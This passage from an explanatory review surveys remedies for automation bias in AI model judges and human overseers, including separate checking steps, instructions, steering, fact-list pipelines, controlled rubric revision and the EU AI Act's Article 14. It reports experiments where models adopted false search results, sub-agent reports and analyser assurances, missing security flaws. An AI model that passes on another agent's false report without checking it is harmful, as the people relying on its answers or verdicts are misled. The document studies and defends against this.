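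Liu and Gao tried a similar method on a model that checks code for security flaws. The model first gave a verdict without the analyser's notes, then reconsidered it with them. This raised accuracy by 5 points when the notes contained false assurances, but that gain could be chance. Accuracy also rose by 5 points when the notes were complete and correct (p = 0.023). The method takes two turns instead of one, and Liu and Gao did not include it in their final test on new data.

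### Instructions, warnings and labels

Training and instructions have not worked well against over-reliance in people. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither can prevent automation bias. Flawed advice also misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

Making people answer for their decisions has worked better, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability can also encourage people to follow advice. Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake when an official recommendation supports it, so holding them responsible for bad outcomes may make them more likely to follow the recommendation.

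An instruction that seems to reduce a model's over-reliance may have done so only by chance. Liu and Gao reworded the analyser's assurances as claims that the model still had to verify. When the assurances were false, the share of flaws the model found rose from 64% to 82%. They had chosen this wording as the best of four on the same functions, so they retested it on new ones. There the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so the rewording had less harm to undo.

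Removing all assurances from the notes did not help either. It made no difference when the assurances were false, and it lowered the share of flaws the model found by 10 points when the notes were true.

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models that used tools to answer questions. One told the models to compare tool results with their internal knowledge, another to verify conflicting results by using the tools again, and the third to report conflicts to the user. The table shows how often false tool results reached the final answer, and how accurate the models were when the tool results were correct.

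| Instruction | False search results adopted | False sub-agent reports adopted | False calculations adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Accuracy with correct sub-agent reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

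The instruction to compare reduced adoption the most for search results and sub-agent reports, but it also made the models reject good information. In web search, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct and lowered adoption by 7.8 points when they were false. Even if every rejected false result led to a correct answer, the instruction would pay off only if more than about 30% of results were false:

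3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30

The instruction to verify is safer because it had almost no effect on accuracy when the results were correct, though it can require more tool calls. It might help more in ordinary use, where a second search may turn up the right answer instead of the same altered one.

Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When the prompt told the models to consider them, the models adopted 70.3% of false search results marked "Low" and 74.9% of those marked "High". Labeling also requires the tool's provider to know which results are unreliable, and a provider that could identify false results accurately would do better to remove them.

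### Changing the model

Training did not solve the problem at the scale Yang and colleagues tested. They showed three models pairs of responses to the same false search result and trained them to prefer the response that resisted it. This lowered adoption of false results by 1.1 to 4.7 points, but the model with the largest reduction also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when its search results were correct. Rewarding models for correct answers made two of the three adopt false results slightly more often.

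They also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. They measured how that activity differed after false and correct calculations, then pushed it in the direction associated with false ones so that the model might be less likely to accept the result. A mild push made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately when the tool was wrong, without harming its accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models had no similar gains in accuracy. The strongest push reduced adoption in all three models but made them less accurate even when the tool was right.

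### Checking the aid in a separate step

Models often fail to check an aid while doing their main task, even when they could detect its errors if asked. Liu and Gao therefore split the work into two calls. In the first, the model compared each of the analyser's notes with the code. In the second, it looked for security flaws, using one list of confirmed notes and another of notes that the code contradicted.

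They developed the method on one set of functions and settled their predictions before running it once on 300 new pairs. The table shows the share of flawed functions that each model identified when the notes contained false assurances.

| Model | Without separate checking | With separate checking | Functions gained / lost | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 | 0.002 |
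| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 | 0.13 |

The result for deepseek-chat is the best evidence so far that a remedy can reduce a model judge's errors caused by a false report, because the researchers could not choose the method to fit the test data. Checking did not change deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, both the gain and a 5-point drop in flaw detection when the notes were true could be due to chance.

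The 12-point gain may include more than reduced deference. Deepseek-chat found only about 60% of the flaws when given true notes, fewer than when it checked false ones. One likely reason is that the false notes described safeguards on the operations that lacked them, so finding that "this value is checked" was false gave the model a strong clue to the flaw. This would also help in practice, but only when the tool's mistakes are about the faulty part of the code.

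Listing the rejected notes as contradicted seemed to help the model more than hiding them. In the development set, it raised accuracy under false assurances by 13 points, compared with 6 when the notes were hidden. The method doubles the number of model calls, although the checking call is short.

Research on people also suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A line number in a security report can make checking easy, but a long argument for a diagnosis may not.

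### Turning "what is missing?" into a list of facts

Judges often miss omissions even without a faulty aid, and a different remedy helps here. Fox and colleagues found that judges got better at spotting facts missing from a clinical note when they listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. They found no useful improvement from rewording the question, asking the judge eight times or having software optimise the prompt.

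The researchers built this into a pipeline with three main steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

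The other method uses a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check them before giving a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag, and the results use the majority of three runs. The optimisation software had written this prompt earlier, but it worked poorly until the researchers let the judge reason at length.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Critical omissions flagged |
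| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | – |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% |

If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, at these rates the pipeline would correctly flag about 49 notes and wrongly flag 22. The single prompt would correctly flag about 74 and wrongly flag 50, so both would miss most of the omissions.

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth of the pipeline's price when each consultation has one note. If several notes share a consultation, the pipeline can reuse its list of facts, and the single prompt then costs about a third as much as the pipeline. But the pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the transcript, while the single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to search the whole note for the problem.

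The list alone explains only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 at telling notes with omissions from complete ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised the score to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which required a verdict on every fact, reached 0.786.

How the system combines those verdicts also matters. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so averaging the verdicts caught only 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

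The exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, and the pipeline works much like the process they used to create the test notes. The single prompt's threshold failed on real notes from commercial products. Only 55.8% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault scored 10, so the rule would have flagged the other 44%. A clinic would have to set its own threshold using notes it knows to be complete. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline's rule caught none of the omissions and the single prompt caught 7%.

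### Extra criteria and outside evidence

Adding criteria can help when people know which errors to expect. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each kind of medical error they had planted. The judge then caught 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence and 86.4% of those that treated a minor problem as urgent. But it also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. People also have to foresee each kind of error for this method to work, and they cannot list every possible clinical mistake.

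Outside evidence can reveal errors that nobody listed in advance. Farrow and colleagues tested a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and decides whether the results support it. The test used 380 pairs of answers whose rubric scores had tied despite a planted error. The program picked out the error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

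However, it flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked whether those answers were correct, so this figure cannot be called a false-alarm rate until someone checks a sample. Some flags may mark real mistakes, while others may come from poor search results or a misreading of good ones.

A flag on a whole answer is therefore a weak reason to reject it, but a list of unsupported claims could help a clinician decide which parts to check. The method requires a search for every claim. A more reliable collection of medical sources might reduce mistaken flags, but the researchers did not try one because of the computing and checking involved.

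### Improving the rubric

When a judge's instructions require it to follow a rubric, the best remedy is often to improve the rubric. But a model that revises a rubric without outside information can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues found this with rubrics for security reports and tested several ways to control the revisions.

One control lets the model delete or merge checks but not add any. On the security reports, this shortened the hand-written rubrics from six checks to four on average without making them less accurate. On conversation summaries, however, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78% to 71%. Merging had produced longer checks that were harder to satisfy.

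A stricter control uses labelled examples to work out what each check contributes. If several checks fail the same report, they share the responsibility equally:

share for each failing check = 1 / number of checks that failed the report

If two checks reject the same flawed report, each gets half the credit. If only one check rejects a correct report, it gets all the blame. The control blocks the addition of any check that has blame, and it blocks the deletion of any check that is the only one to reject a particular flawed report.

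Revisions made under this control can still remove a check for a rare fault if the labelled examples contain too few cases of that fault. Asgari and colleagues therefore also froze every check that came from a person or human labels. On security reports, nine of ten series of revisions made with both controls stayed within 5 points of the original rubric's performance. On the conversation summaries, the controls recovered only about half of the loss from unrestricted revision.

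A simpler control accepts a revision only if the rubric still works on a set of labelled reports. It rejected most of the harmful revisions, but accepted one that changed no verdicts on four computer systems and cut the pass rate of correct reports on eight others from 95.8% to 70.8%. All these controls except deletion-only revision need labelled examples or a record of where each check came from. They are also better at keeping a rubric from getting worse than at fixing a bad one.

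Studying what separates good answers from bad ones can produce better rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers in which one was preferred. A language model suggested criteria that distinguished the two answers in each pair, and a program learned which criteria mattered for which requests. The system then wrote slightly worse versions of good answers and added criteria to distinguish them from the originals. For a new request, it selects six criteria before seeing any answers.

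The table shows how often the judge GPT-OSS-120B chose the better answer on RubricBench, the set of difficult pairs built by Zhang and colleagues.

| Rubric | All pairs | Safety pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the judge | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Selected by Sun and colleagues' system | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Written by human experts | 83.1% | 92.5% |

The system performed almost as well as human rubrics. It remained behind on safety, but only by about seven pairs. Running the system requires no new human rubrics, but Sun and colleagues needed more than 36,000 examples to build it. The experiment also does not show that the judge became more sceptical. Better criteria give a judge fewer mistakes to copy, but it may still follow a bad criterion.

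### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, names automation bias. Companies that provide a "high-risk" AI system must design and supply it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

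High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and the courts, as well as many medical devices. Article 14 concerns oversight by people, so it does not require a model judge to resist automation bias. Using a model to score other models on a research benchmark is not on the high-risk list. But if a company used a model judge inside a high-risk system, such as one that marks students' exams, people would have to be able to oversee that system.

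Awareness alone may not reduce over-reliance much, since training and warnings have a weak record. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, with some exceptions, at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This could catch more errors than a warning, provided that the second person does not simply accept the first one's decision.

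The original law set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14 in late 2026.
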